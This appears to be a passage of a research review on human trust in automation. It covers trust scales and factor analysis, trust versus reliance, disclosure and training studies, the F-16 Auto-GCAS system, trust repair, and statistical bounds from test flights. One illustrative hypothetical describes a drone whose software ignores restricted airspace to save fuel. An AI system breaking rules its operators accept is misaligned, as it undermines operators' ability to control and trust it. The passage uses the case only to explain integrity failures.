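The intervals overlap so much that the ranking means little, but all three types seem to matter. Razin and Feigh conclude that measuring capability alone may be a mistake. Their figures don't show whether one type can make up for another, however, because adding up separate contributions already assumes that it can. To test this, researchers would have to check whether better performance raises trust less when moral trust is low.

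People's stated intention to use a system may follow a different pattern. Its partial correlation with capability-based trust was 0.33 after a correction for unpublished results, compared with 0.12 for structural trust. The 0.12 comes from one study, and its interval includes zero. If the difference is real, people may be willing to use a capable system that they don't expect to follow the rules.

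### How researchers count dimensions

Researchers usually look for dimensions with factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. Suppose 200 operators rate a drone as reliable, skilled, ethical and sincere. Their ratings for "reliable" and "skilled" correlate at 0.8, and so do those for "ethical" and "sincere", but each rating in one pair correlates with each in the other at only 0.3. The answers look as if they came from two underlying opinions. Researchers call such inferred opinions factors. A question's loading, typically between 0 and 1, shows how closely its answers follow a factor.

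Principal components analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted combination of items that captures the most variation, then the one that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If each item contributes one unit of variation, the components in this example capture 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2 of the four units. A common rule is to keep any component that captures more than one unit, so the researcher reports two dimensions.

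If the correlations between the pairs rise from 0.3 to 0.6, the components capture 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the same rule leaves only one dimension. Yet the words within each pair still correlate more strongly with each other than with words from the other pair. People may distinguish skill from honesty and still give similar ratings for both, especially if the systems in the study are either good in both respects or bad in both.

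In exploratory factor analysis, researchers use the answers to find which questions group together. In confirmatory factor analysis, they specify the groups beforehand and test how well the answers fit them. A good fit supports the grouping but not necessarily its label. For example, answers to five questions labeled "purpose" could correlate because all five ask whether the system will keep working.

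### Scales that divide trust differently

The scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 is the most widely used in this field. They derived its 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from words that people associated with trust and distrust. Chancey and colleagues began with Lee and See's theory instead. They took three of the five groups of questions in Madsen and Gregor's 25-item scale of trust in computers and matched them to performance, process and purpose. Malle and Ullman built their Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) from single words and short phrases that could describe either a person or a robot.

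| Scale | Items | Claimed dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues, 2000 | 12 | Trust; distrust |
| Chancey and colleagues, 2017 | Three of the five groups in a 25-item scale | Performance; process; purpose |
| MDMT version 1, 2019 | 16 | Capacity trust (reliable, capable); moral trust (ethical, sincere) |
| MDMT version 2, 2020 | 20 | Performance trust (reliable, competent); moral trust (ethical, transparent, benevolent) |

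Trust scales can use similar labels for different questions. In Chancey and colleagues' scale, *process* means that the operator understands the system and can predict what it will do. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists the full "transparent" group in the MDMT as "transparent", "genuine", "sincere" and "candid". These words concern honesty, and an operator could find a drone candid without understanding its route planner. The scales also differ on purpose. Chancey and colleagues' scale measures it with questions about faith in how the system will cope with untried situations. The MDMT's closest group is "benevolent", with items such as "kind" and "considerate", which measure how much goodwill the operator attributes to the system rather than how well the operator knows what the designers intended.

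In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also object to the performance questions in Chancey and colleagues' scale, because they cover reliability but not all of performance. By that standard, Chancey and colleagues' scale would be a poor way to compare a drone that reliably finds wide cracks with one that sometimes finds narrow ones.

In *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, Malle and Ullman (2023) describe how the MDMT began with 62 words and phrases, each of which participants placed between "capacity trust" and "personal trust". The researchers expected the terms to form two groups but found four. For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into between two and six unlabelled groups. Most (74%) used at least four, and the labels they then wrote fitted five themes, with "competent", "dependable",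 "moral", "honest" and "caring" the most frequent.

The sorting shows that people distinguish five ideas when they think about the words, but not that they make five separate judgements about a robot. Malle and Ullman acknowledge this gap. When people rate an actual agent, the groups of items often correlate above 0.5, and principal components analysis typically finds only two factors.

### A test of four dimensions that found two

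*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) tested whether ratings on the first version's four dimensions would change separately in response to different news about a robot. Ullman and Malle recruited 798 people online and analysed answers from 759. Each participant read about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane, and rated it on all 16 items. The participant then read that the robot had become more or less reliable, capable, ethical or sincere, and rated it again. The four settings, four qualities and two directions of change made 32 conditions, with about 25 people in each.

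In the airport, the robot chose suspicious travellers for pat-downs. The researchers changed its reliability by telling participants that it now completed the task either 10 or 4 times out of 10, instead of 7. They made it less ethical by saying that it now disregarded the airport's procedures.

Ratings of "reliable" and "capable" moved together, and so did ratings of "ethical" and "sincere". If the four dimensions were separate, news about reliability should mainly have changed the reliability ratings. An analysis of changes in all 16 ratings found two components. The first contained the eight reliable and capable items and explained 35.2% of the variation, and the second contained the eight ethical and sincere items and explained 29.4%.

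The result supports a division between capacity and moral trust, but it is weaker evidence against finer divisions. Only the news about reliability and ethics had much effect. To make the robot seem more capable, the researchers said that it now worked by itself, and to make it seem less capable, they said that a supervisor had to prompt it. These descriptions concern its independence more than its skill. With only one effective change for each kind of trust, the experiment had little chance of separating "capable" from "reliable" or "sincere" from "ethical". It does show that people generalise, because a robot that finishes its task more often also seems more skilled to them. Lee and See describe this kind of inference.

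*Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman, 2021), the dissertation behind the second version, kept both levels, grouping five dimensions under two broad factors. Malle and Ullman report that the five sets of ratings responded differently in the dissertation's final study. For instance, information about kindness changed benevolence ratings more than it changed the others. This is better evidence for five dimensions than the word sorting, because participants were judging a particular robot or person.

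But those judgements were still about descriptions. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) criticises this method of validation because the measure may not work as well when people interact with a robot. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) used a physical robot that a hidden person controlled. After the robot violated participants' trust, their moral trust dropped significantly (*p* = 0.003) but their performance trust did not (*p* = 0.07). However, technical problems had reduced the sample from 24 people to 14, and these *p*-values don't show that moral trust fell further than performance trust.

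In the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* entry, outside reviewers credited the first version with meeting 8 of 13 guidelines for developing a scale, but not the one for reporting a test of validity. They credited the second version with only 3, mainly because the details are in Ullman's dissertation rather than the published paper, so the lower score is not evidence that the newer version is worse.

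### Two scales that barely agree

In 2024, researchers at Old Dominion University compared Jian and colleagues' scale with Chancey and colleagues'. They pooled ratings from 129 students in four flight-simulator experiments that all used the same kind of imperfect alert. The students had rated the alert more than once, so the researchers used a multilevel confirmatory factor analysis, which separates changes in one person's ratings from differences between people.

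Both scales had the structure their designers claimed. Jian and colleagues' scale had distinct trust and distrust factors, and the other had distinct performance, process and purpose factors. But overall scores on the two scales were only weakly related. Jian and colleagues' trust items predicted all three of the other scale's factors, with small to medium effects, while their distrust items predicted none.

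The findings of individual experiments depended on the choice of scale. In one of the four, a heavier workload lowered trust on Chancey and colleagues' scale but not on Jian and colleagues'. In another, Jian and colleagues' scale showed more trust among people with three tasks than among people with two, while Chancey and colleagues' scale showed no difference.

The Old Dominion researchers conclude that distrust is a separate construct, not just low trust. If so, the usual practice of reversing the distrust answers and averaging them with the rest is a mistake. Suppose an operator relies on the alert but watches it warily, so she answers 6 out of 7 on both the trust and the distrust items. Her reversed distrust score is 2, so her average is 4 if the two sets count equally. An operator with no opinion who answers 4 to everything gets the same average.

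The scales may be only weakly related because of how the questions are worded. Razin and Feigh warn that positively and negatively worded questions can form separate factors because people respond differently to the wording, and they advise caution about factors that rest on this difference alone. Few students are likely to think an engine alert is deceptive, and if nearly all of them rate that item low, it can't correlate strongly with anything. The weak relation is still a good reason not to treat the scales as interchangeable, but it doesn't settle whether operators hold trust and distrust as separate attitudes, particularly for systems more complex than an alert.

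The number of dimensions may also depend on experience. Cui and colleagues wrote 21 questions based on Lee and See's account and tested them on people in China. The final scale had 11 items and the expected three dimensions (performance, process and purpose) for products people had used, but 14 items and two dimensions for products they had only heard about. People may need experience with a product before they can tell the three dimensions apart. But the products also differed, which could explain the result equally well. The researchers asked about familiar products, such as phone navigation, in the first case and products not yet on the market, such as highly automated cars, in the second.

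### Sixty-two questionnaires

Razin and Feigh found 62 different trust questionnaires in 173 experiments. Twelve of them accounted for nearly half of all uses, and about a third of the experimenters had made up their own. For 24% of the questionnaires, nobody had reported checking whether the answers were consistent or whether the questions measured what they were meant to. For another 24%, the only check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer questions on the same subject.

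A high alpha does not prove that a scale is good. Alpha rises as researchers add questions, and Razin and Feigh regard a value above 0.95 as a sign of redundancy. Chancey and colleagues' scale has an alpha of 0.97 overall and 0.96 for performance. People answer its questions consistently, but perhaps partly because several are nearly the same.

*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which concerns Jian and colleagues' scale, warns that altering the components of a validated questionnaire can easily compromise its validity. For example, a team that drops the item about deception because it sounds odd for a drone can't assume that the original validation still applies.

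Razin and Feigh see a consensus despite the differing names. Of the 25 multi-factor questionnaires they judged reliable and valid, 76% had a factor for capability-based trust, 60% for affective trust and 36% for structural trust. In their combined model, an operator asks whether the system shares her goal, whether it can achieve that goal, and whether it will follow the rules in doing so. Her answers influence her general trust in the system, which then influences her intention to use it.

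Some of this agreement comes from the method. Razin and Feigh decided which factor names belonged together, and put "purpose", "helpfulness", "safety" and "benevolence" under affective trust. Experimenters also borrow questions from one another, so two scales with the same factor may not be independent evidence for it. Of the 29 relationships between factors that Razin and Feigh examined, 15 came from a single source. Affective and capability-based trust correlated at 0.66 in the two sources that tested the link, which is high enough that a short questionnaire may not distinguish them.

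### Ratings and behaviour

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* reviews the methods in use and sorts them into self-report, behaviour and physiological signals. Only behaviour shows directly whether an operator relied on the system. Razin and Feigh found a strong link between general trust and the intention to use a system (a partial correlation of 0.63 after correction), but intention was also measured by questionnaire. Someone who has just said she trusts a drone may also say she would use it, partly to be consistent.

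Behaviour follows ratings less closely. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Workload, risk and self-confidence partly explain why. Sometimes behaviour also varies too little for ratings to predict differences between people. In the main Georgia Tech evacuation experiment, for example, all 26 people followed the robot.

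Trust and reliance can be weakly correlated across operators but closely related within each one. Suppose one operator rates her trust at 40 on Monday and 60 on Friday, and uses the drone for 60% of her flights on Monday and 80% on Friday. A colleague who generally gives higher ratings goes from 70 to 90, and her usage matches the first operator's on both days. Each operator relies on the drone more when her trust is higher. But on either day, their ratings differ by 30 points while their usage is the same. Lee's model of the pasteurisation plant fitted well partly because it included a separate baseline for each operator. Ratings may therefore work better for tracking one operator over time than for identifying which of two operators is more cautious.

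In *Does Trust Even Matter?* (Fink, Brown and colleagues, 2025), people's decisions to use an automated vehicle did not match the distrust they had first reported. Fink and colleagues use cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, to explain how participants reconciled the two. They also stress the role of the situation, and suggest that controlled, low-risk settings could help people accept such vehicles. A person may get into a vehicle she distrusts if she thinks little can go wrong, so her choice on a quiet test route is a poor guide to what she would do in city traffic.

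Behaviour can also test whether the dimensions are worth separating. Malle and Ullman suggest that predictive tests may be more useful than component analysis when ratings correlate strongly, because two closely related judgements can still lead to different actions. In a combined analysis of three experiments on where people look, participants who trusted the automation's performance more looked less at the task it was handling. Their ratings of process and purpose showed no such relation, though three experiments could have missed a weak one. A supervisor who wants to know which operators will stop checking the system should probably ask how much they trust its performance, because an overall trust score would include ratings that may not predict checking.

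## Building, correcting and repairing an operator's trust

Training, disclosure and repair should aim to calibrate trust, not simply increase it. A method that raises trust regardless of the system's record will make some operators safer but endanger others.

Too little trust can be as harmful as too much. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a slide presentation from a society of air safety investigators, describes a US Army Black Hawk helicopter that crashed in the Gulf of Mexico in 2015. The crew took off at night in fog and soon became disoriented. They set up the automatic hover but did not engage it until far too late, and seven Marines and four Louisiana Guardsmen died. The slides present this as a case of distrust, which may be right, but the disoriented crew may also not have realised how badly they needed the automation.

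### Practice that includes failures

An operator's direct experience of a system is mainly of its performance. A good system rarely fails during training, so she may finish without learning what a failure looks like or how to recover from one.

An instructor can stage some failures for a trainee operator, but she may then overestimate how often the drone fails. If he stages five failures in 50 flights with a drone that normally fails once in a hundred, she will have seen it fail ten times as often as it really does. Staged failures can teach her what goes wrong, but the instructor has to tell her which ones were staged and give her the real failure rate.

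In 2019, researchers at Ulm University published two driving-simulator experiments that followed people's trust through their first drive in an automated car. In the first, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while supervising a car that could drive itself on a motorway and overtake slower traffic. The simulation paused after each of seven overtakes so they could rate their trust from 1 to 7. For 15 people the car worked perfectly, and their average trust rose from 4.88 to 5.72. For the other 16 it malfunctioned halfway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their average trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, rose to 5.74 after the next overtake, and reached 5.99 by the seventh.

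So one malfunction had no lasting effect on trust. It is hard to say whether that was appropriate. A failure during a short drive is a reason to trust a car less, but this car stopped itself safely, and drivers may reasonably have found that reassuring. The simulated car had no true failure rate to compare with the ratings, so the experiment shows how trust recovers but not whether the recovered trust was calibrated.

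Participants' trust also dropped after take-over requests, in which the car announces that it has reached the limit of what it can handle and the driver must steer, even though such a request means that the car is working as designed. The drop after the first request was temporary. After the second, which came at the end of the drive, trust in the group without a malfunction fell from 5.72 to 5.12, and then to 5.02 once the car was driving itself again. Repeated requests may lower trust for longer, or the experiment may have ended too soon for trust to recover. Either way, people who learn from experience alone may trust a system less because of behaviour that keeps them safe.

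### Telling operators about limits in advance

An operator who knows an autonomous system's limits beforehand has less reason to mistake a take-over request for a fault. Disclosing those limits explains the system's process, including why it fails, and the conditions in which its performance will drop. The makers may worry that disclosure will discourage her from using the system.

The second Ulm experiment tested this on 47 people. Before the main drive, about half heard that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the car's sensors and make it stop, and they experienced such a malfunction in a practice drive. The others heard only that the car had a safe mode in case of a malfunction. Average trust before the main drive was 5.19 in the informed groups and 5.33 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. However, an experiment this small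 would usually detect only a difference of about 0.8 points or more, so disclosure may still lower trust modestly.

The benefit appeared when the car malfunctioned. Drivers in the first experiment had also experienced a malfunction during practice, but nobody had explained it to them, so the two experiments allow a rough comparison.

| Preparation for a malfunction | People | Trust before it | Just after | After the next overtake |
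|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice but no explanation (first experiment) | 16 | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Neither (second experiment) | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Practice and explanation (second experiment) | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Practice without an explanation did not prevent the drop, which suggests that the explanation mattered more than the practice. This conclusion is tentative because the two experiments used different people and different games. The researchers also tested each group's drop separately, without testing whether one was larger than another. The second experiment's groups had only 11 and 12 people, so the difference of about 0.4 points could be partly due to chance.

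A driver who has learned about glare should trust the car less beside a white lorry and as much as before elsewhere, so preventing any drop in trust is not quite the goal. The participants rated the car as a whole, so we can't tell from their answers whether disclosure had this effect. A better test would have been to record how closely they watched the road as they overtook a white lorry.

A warning just before a likely failure may be more useful than one given at the start. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* (Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch, 2021), 32 people dismantled vehicle batteries alongside a virtual robot. Accurate spoken feedback preserved trust when a failure was expected but made no difference when the robot was working reliably, so constant reassurance seems unnecessary. The paper also cites an experiment with a remotely operated robot in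 which showing the robot's confidence in its sensors helped people choose between manual and automatic control without changing how much they trusted the robot, a benefit that trust ratings alone would have missed.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested disclosure on many more people and compared their trust with a system's real accuracy. "XAI" is explainable AI, which gives reasons or other cues along with its output. The researchers recruited 418 members of the UK public to assess an AI system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the prediction. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy from 0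 to 100. Those who estimated accuracy best could earn a bonus.

The introduction had five versions. One had no examples, one had two confident predictions, one had two unconfident predictions and one had one of each. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction. Each participant also received one of five sets of photographs, and the system made more mistakes on some sets than on others.

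Disclosure had little effect, whether the examples were confident or unconfident. The fifth introduction changed ratings of individual predictions compared with the version that had no examples, but Ventura and colleagues call the differences inconsistent. It had no significant effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once they allowed for differences between people, such as their general readiness to trust AI.

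They conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. They measured calibration as the gap between a person's ratings and the system's actual accuracy on the photographs she saw. On average, the set of photographs explained 30.6% of the variation in this gap for case-by-case trust, and the introduction added only 3.2 percentage points. But this comparison favours the photographs, because the gap depends on the system's accuracy, which differs between sets. If everyone rated every prediction at 70 without looking at it, the gap would be 0 on a set where the system is right 70% of the time and 20 on a set where it is right 50% of the time. The set would then explain all the variation in the gap without having affected anyone's trust. The trust ratings themselves are a fairer test. The set of photographs explained 6.4% of their variation and the introduction added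 5.4 percentage points, so the two were almost equally important.

Ventura and colleagues also did not find that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This is weak evidence against learning from experience, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses, so participants could not learn how often the system was wrong. Participants in Holland and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares had the same problem.

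Disclosure probably works best when it names a condition that the operator can recognise in time to act. The disclosures in the two studies differed in this respect. A driver can see a white lorry coming and knows what to expect, but a member of the public who learns that blurring affects a melanoma score still can't tell which of the next 15 scores to doubt.

### A collision-avoidance system that pilots first resisted

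The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is one of the few automated systems for which researchers have studied trust among the people who depend on it at work. It compares an F-16 fighter's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), collisions with the ground accounted for about half of F-16 losses and 75% of pilot deaths. These crashes can happen when pilots black out under high acceleration, lose their sense of which way is up, or concentrate too hard on a target.

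Timing was the hard part of the design. The website Fighter Sweep describes a training flight in which a student's aircraft went into a steep dive. His instructor told him to recover at 12,320 feet and again at 10,800 feet. As the instructor called a third time, Auto-GCAS began to pull up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. An aircraft diving at 55 degrees at that speed loses about 900 feet per second. If the system always acted one second earlier, it would have another 900 feet to spare, but it would also take control from pilots who were diving low on purpose.

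Engineers call this a nuisance activation, and it has worse consequences than most false alarms because the pilot can't just ignore it. A 2015 case study of test pilots found that their trust depended on an algorithm free of nuisance activations, recovery manoeuvres that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. The first and third concern the system's performance, while the second makes its process familiar. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014), who studied the engineers' side of the project, credit its success partly to how closely the engineers and test pilots shared a way of working.

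The Air Force added the system to its fleet in September 2014 after decades of development, according to *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, an article from Wright-Patterson AFB, where some of the researchers worked. Many pilots had opposed it. *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, quotes Skoog, who worked on the system at NASA, describing "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction. Skoog had tested the system and had reason to welcome the change, so his account needs support from the pilots themselves.

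In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They asked how the pilots' opinions of the system had developed, how well they understood it, what stories they had heard about it and whether it had changed how they flew. Interviews suit these questions, but pilots who now like the system may misremember how much they once disliked it. An online survey of 142 operational pilots found that those who thought the system more useful also used it more. Because the pilots were surveyed only once, the results can't show which came first.

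If pilots' opinion did turn within weeks, few can have changed their minds because the system had saved them. *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Most pilots will never need it, but they could quickly learn that it didn't interfere with their normal flying. A pilot who makes 20 flights without a nuisance activation can't rule out a rate as high as 14% per flight. But if 25 pilots in a squadron share their experience after 20 such flights each, their 500 flights make a rate above 0.6% unlikely. Shared accounts are therefore better evidence than any one pilot's experience, provided that pilots also pass on the bad ones.

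Each report of a saved aircraft is strong evidence that Auto-GCAS can prevent a crash, especially if the pilot was unconscious and could not have done so. But a list of saves leaves out nuisance activations and any crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL quotes a statement that Auto-GCAS has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for some F-16s. The statement would be better evidence if it came with the number of such crashes before and after the system was introduced, and the hours flown.

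Pilots also knew that the system's only purpose was to stop them from flying into the ground, and they had every reason to share it. But they knew this while they were still resisting the system, so knowing and sharing its purpose was not enough. They seem to have worried that it would interfere, and only its behaviour could settle that. Having a single purpose may have made its behaviour easier to judge, since any activation well clear of the ground was plainly a mistake. Operators of a drone that weighs several goals against each other would find it harder to tell a mistake from a sensible choice.

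### Repairing trust after a failure

After a failure, a system or the people responsible for it can apologise, explain what happened, promise to do better or deny responsibility. The system can also work properly from then on. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) summarises a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert of experiments on repairing trust in robots. Apologies worked better soon after the failure than later, and explanations worked less well when the failure was severe. Denials and promises had mixed results, though researchers have often tested promises only in combination with an apology or explanation. No method was consistently better than the others.

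These methods give the operator different information. An apology is mainly about the system's purpose, since it suggests that the system or its makers care about the harm. A machine's apology is weak evidence of this, because programmers can make any robot apologise. A promise is about future performance, but the operator can't check it yet. An explanation is about process, and it is useful if it tells her when the failure is likely to happen again. A false explanation will put her on guard in the wrong conditions.

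Someone has to establish whether trust should be repaired before trying to repair it. If the fault remains, lower trust is the correct response, and a successful apology creates overtrust. Alhaji and colleagues describe a classification by Tolmeijer and colleagues that helps with this decision by separating failures of design, failures in which the system does not act as intended, failures in which it acts as intended but not as the person expected, and failures caused by the user. A driver surprised by a take-over request may need only an explanation. If the sensors are faulty, engineers should replace them before anyone tries to restore the driver's trust.

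Changed behaviour is the most convincing way to repair trust, but it takes time. Suppose a drone has crashed and its engineers say they have fixed it. The operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the fix worked. The drone will fail on 2% of flights if it did and 30% if it did not. After five successful flights, she can be 84% sure the fix worked. Webb and Hunt cite a 2021 study by Guo and Yang in which people's trust also rose as they watched a robot complete tasks successfully.

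How easily trust recovers probably depends on how much harm the failure could have caused. The drivers at Ulm regained their trust after a single overtake, but their car had stopped safely. In a 2024 experiment by Webb, Hunt and colleagues, 22 people each worked with two robots in a simulated search, and the researchers deliberately cut communications partway through. One participant said they would have died in a real gas leak, and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." One person's remark can't establish the average response, but it does show that a failure to help can feel like more than a technical fault.

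### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

A drone that flies through the restricted airspace over a hospital may have misread its position, which is a failure of competence. Alternatively, its software may have ignored the restriction to save fuel. That would be a failure of integrity in Mayer and colleagues' sense, because the drone broke a rule that its operator accepts. The flight looks the same in both cases, so the operator needs the drone's logs or an honest explanation to tell them apart.

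Ullman and Malle found that capacity trust and moral trust were separate, and a small 2023 experiment with a physical robot gave tentative evidence that a failure may damage one more than the other.

There is much less evidence about which repair suits which failure. The robot in Kox and colleagues' experiment explained itself as it turned, before anything had gone wrong, so it was preventing damage to trust rather than repairing it. Ullman and Malle measured how news changed trust but did not test an apology or a promise. The results in Esterwood and Robert's review may be mixed because experiments on repair have staged different kinds of failure.

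There are still two good reasons to expect integrity to be harder to restore. First, an operator who has found that a drone ignores its restrictions has less reason to believe its promise to obey them, whereas a drone that misread its position may still have reported honestly. Second, ordinary good performance is weak evidence of integrity. Five successful flights were fairly strong evidence that the engineers had repaired the crashed drone. But if only one flight in 20 offers a shortcut through restricted airspace, there is a 77% chance that the next five will offer none, and the operator would then learn nothing from them about whether the drone now obeys the rule. Her engineers could test this by planning flights that offer such a shortcut.

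### Keeping trust high enough for the mission

Repair begins after trust has been lost, which may be too late for a team searching a burning building. Webb and Hunt propose "trust satisficing", which means managing trust throughout a mission and aiming for a level that is good enough for the task. They divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity, and expect that how much trust people need will depend on the situation. A firefighter who is happy to let a robot map an empty building may need to trust it much more before she lets it move among casualties.

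Before the mission, team members fill in a short survey about their trust in the robots, learn how the robots make decisions and where they are likely to fail, and agree on who will control what and when control should pass from the robot to a person. During the mission, software uses a probabilistic network to estimate each person's trust from signals such as how often they override the robot, how closely they watch it and how near they stand to it. The software then compares this estimate with the level of trust the next task requires.

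If trust is too low, the robot can explain itself or apologise. The team can also give a person more control, so that it needs less trust. This option is more attractive because it works even if the person's doubts are justified. If trust is too high, the robot can warn that the next task may be beyond it, which Webb and Hunt call "trust dampening". After the mission, the team reviews the records and simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently.

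The main objection is that nobody has shown that software can measure trust well enough to do this. Webb and Hunt accept that the evidence for their signals needs to be stronger. In the experiment with 22 people, changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most, but a correlation in such a small group doesn't show that the measure is reliable. Overrides are also an ambiguous sign of distrust, because a firefighter may override a robot she trusts if she has seen a hole in the floor.

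If trust were rarely too low, even a fairly good gauge could raise mostly false alarms, and the robot would mostly apologize to people who had no complaint. Basing the target level of trust on the mission is also dangerous, because a team that urgently needs a robot needs to trust it a great deal, whether or not the robot is reliable. The software would have to estimate the robot's trustworthiness in the present conditions as well as the team's trust, or it could lead people to rely on a robot that was about to fail.

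### Handlers for opaque systems

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) relies on people rather than software to keep trust at the right level. He is concerned with opaque AI systems, particularly in war. Nobody can follow how these systems get from input to output. He argues that familiarity with such a system matters more than transparency, and that soldiers should treat it roughly as a handler treats a combat dog. The handler can't see into the dog's mind, but he knows from long acquaintance what it does well and when it is likely to misbehave.

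A handler would work with the system from an early stage. While engineers train it, he would see what data they use and what mistakes it makes, and he would try to trick or break it. In the field, he would decide whether it was safe and lawful to use, and he would answer for the result. Afterwards, he would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining. This would teach him how the system performs in many conditions and give him a practical feel for how it works. Because he would try to make it fail, he would not have to wait for rare failures to occur, as he would in ordinary training.

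Wood wants handlers to consider more than performance. A targeting system may hit enemy vehicles reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby. Another may hit them less reliably because it holds back when civilians are at risk. Drawing on Malle and Ullman, he argues that it is a mistake to rank the two on a single scale of trustworthiness.

The most serious difficulty is that familiarity may increase trust more than it improves prediction. In Wood's own comparison, pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but he concedes in a footnote that the owners are not always as good as the psychologist at predicting what the animals will do. Trusting an animal more while predicting its behaviour less well is overtrust. Wood accepts that handlers will also need some technical knowledge, and that even an experienced handler can't be sure how a system will behave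 in surroundings that are new to it. Unlike a dog, a system can also have its behaviour changed overnight by a software update, which can leave the handler's sense of it out of date.

Wood himself raises other differences between dogs and machines. A dog's mistake affects only that dog's work, but a faulty program may run on hundreds of drones at once, too many for any single handler to manage. Dogs can also show sincerity, and it is unclear how a machine could.

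People may also become too attached to machines. Wood repeats reports of a bomb-disposal soldier who had tears in his eyes when he brought in a damaged robot for repair, and of another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. These robots are supposed to take risks so that soldiers don't have to. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program and loading it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that losing the vehicle would not mean losing the partner. This might stop a handler from running into gunfire to recover a vehicle, but he could still be reluctant to report that the program had become unsafe.

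Wood's argument is philosophical, and he says that the effects of explanations on handlers need empirical study. The effects of familiarity also need empirical study. Researchers could ask handlers and ordinary users to predict, before each run, whether a system would fail. If the handlers trusted the system more than the ordinary users did but predicted its failures no better, familiarity would have made their calibration worse.

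## Testing, assurance and staged authority

A handler who works with one system for years still sees only some of the conditions it could face. An organisation can pool data from thousands of test flights, inspect the software and investigate every failure, then tell operators what they can trust the system to do and within what limits. An operator who accepts this assurance is also trusting the organisation. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues note in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* that a user's trust in a system depends partly on trust in the institutions behind it, and that classifications of trustworthiness rarely account for this.

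### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a company wants to claim that its bridge-inspection drone hits something on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000. Its testers make *n* flights without a collision. If the true collision rate is *p* and the flights are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

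Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3/n*

If a drone completes about 3,000 flights without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate is about 1 in 1,000 flights. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests this long would have included a collision. The true rate may be far lower. The result doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, because that chance also depends on how good such drones usually are.

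| Claimed collision rate | Flights needed with no collisions | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The testers should choose a column before they start. If they plan 3,000 flights and extend the test to 4,700 only after one collision, they give the drone a second chance to pass. A drone with a true collision rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 flights would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

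A drone also has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass a test of 3,000 flights without a collision. A drone that averages one collision in 3,000 flights comfortably meets the claim, but has only a 37% chance of passing. At an average of one in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

The flights must also be independent, which is hard to arrange. If the testers make 100 flights a day for 30 days, each day's flights share the same weather and maintenance. In the extreme case, where all of a day's flights would turn out the same way, the testers have 30 trials rather than 3,000, and the upper bound is nearly 10%.

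### What a new site or a software update does to the claim

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose 95% of the 3,000 flights were in clear air and only 150 were in fog or dust. The drone's collision rate in fog or dust could then be as high as 2% (3/150). If a buyer flies in those conditions 60% of the time, the testers can't rule out an overall rate of 1.2%, which is 12 times the claim. The test gives no bound for snow because none of the flights were in snow.

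An update can weaken the claim even if the environment stays the same, because the 3,000 flights tested the old software. If engineers change only the colour of a menu, they can reasonably argue that the old flights still count. They can't assume this after retraining the software that recognises obstacles, because retraining it to recognise cables better could make it worse at recognising branches. At 100 flights a day, repeating the full test takes 30 days, so a company that updates this software every fortnight would never finish a test before the next update.

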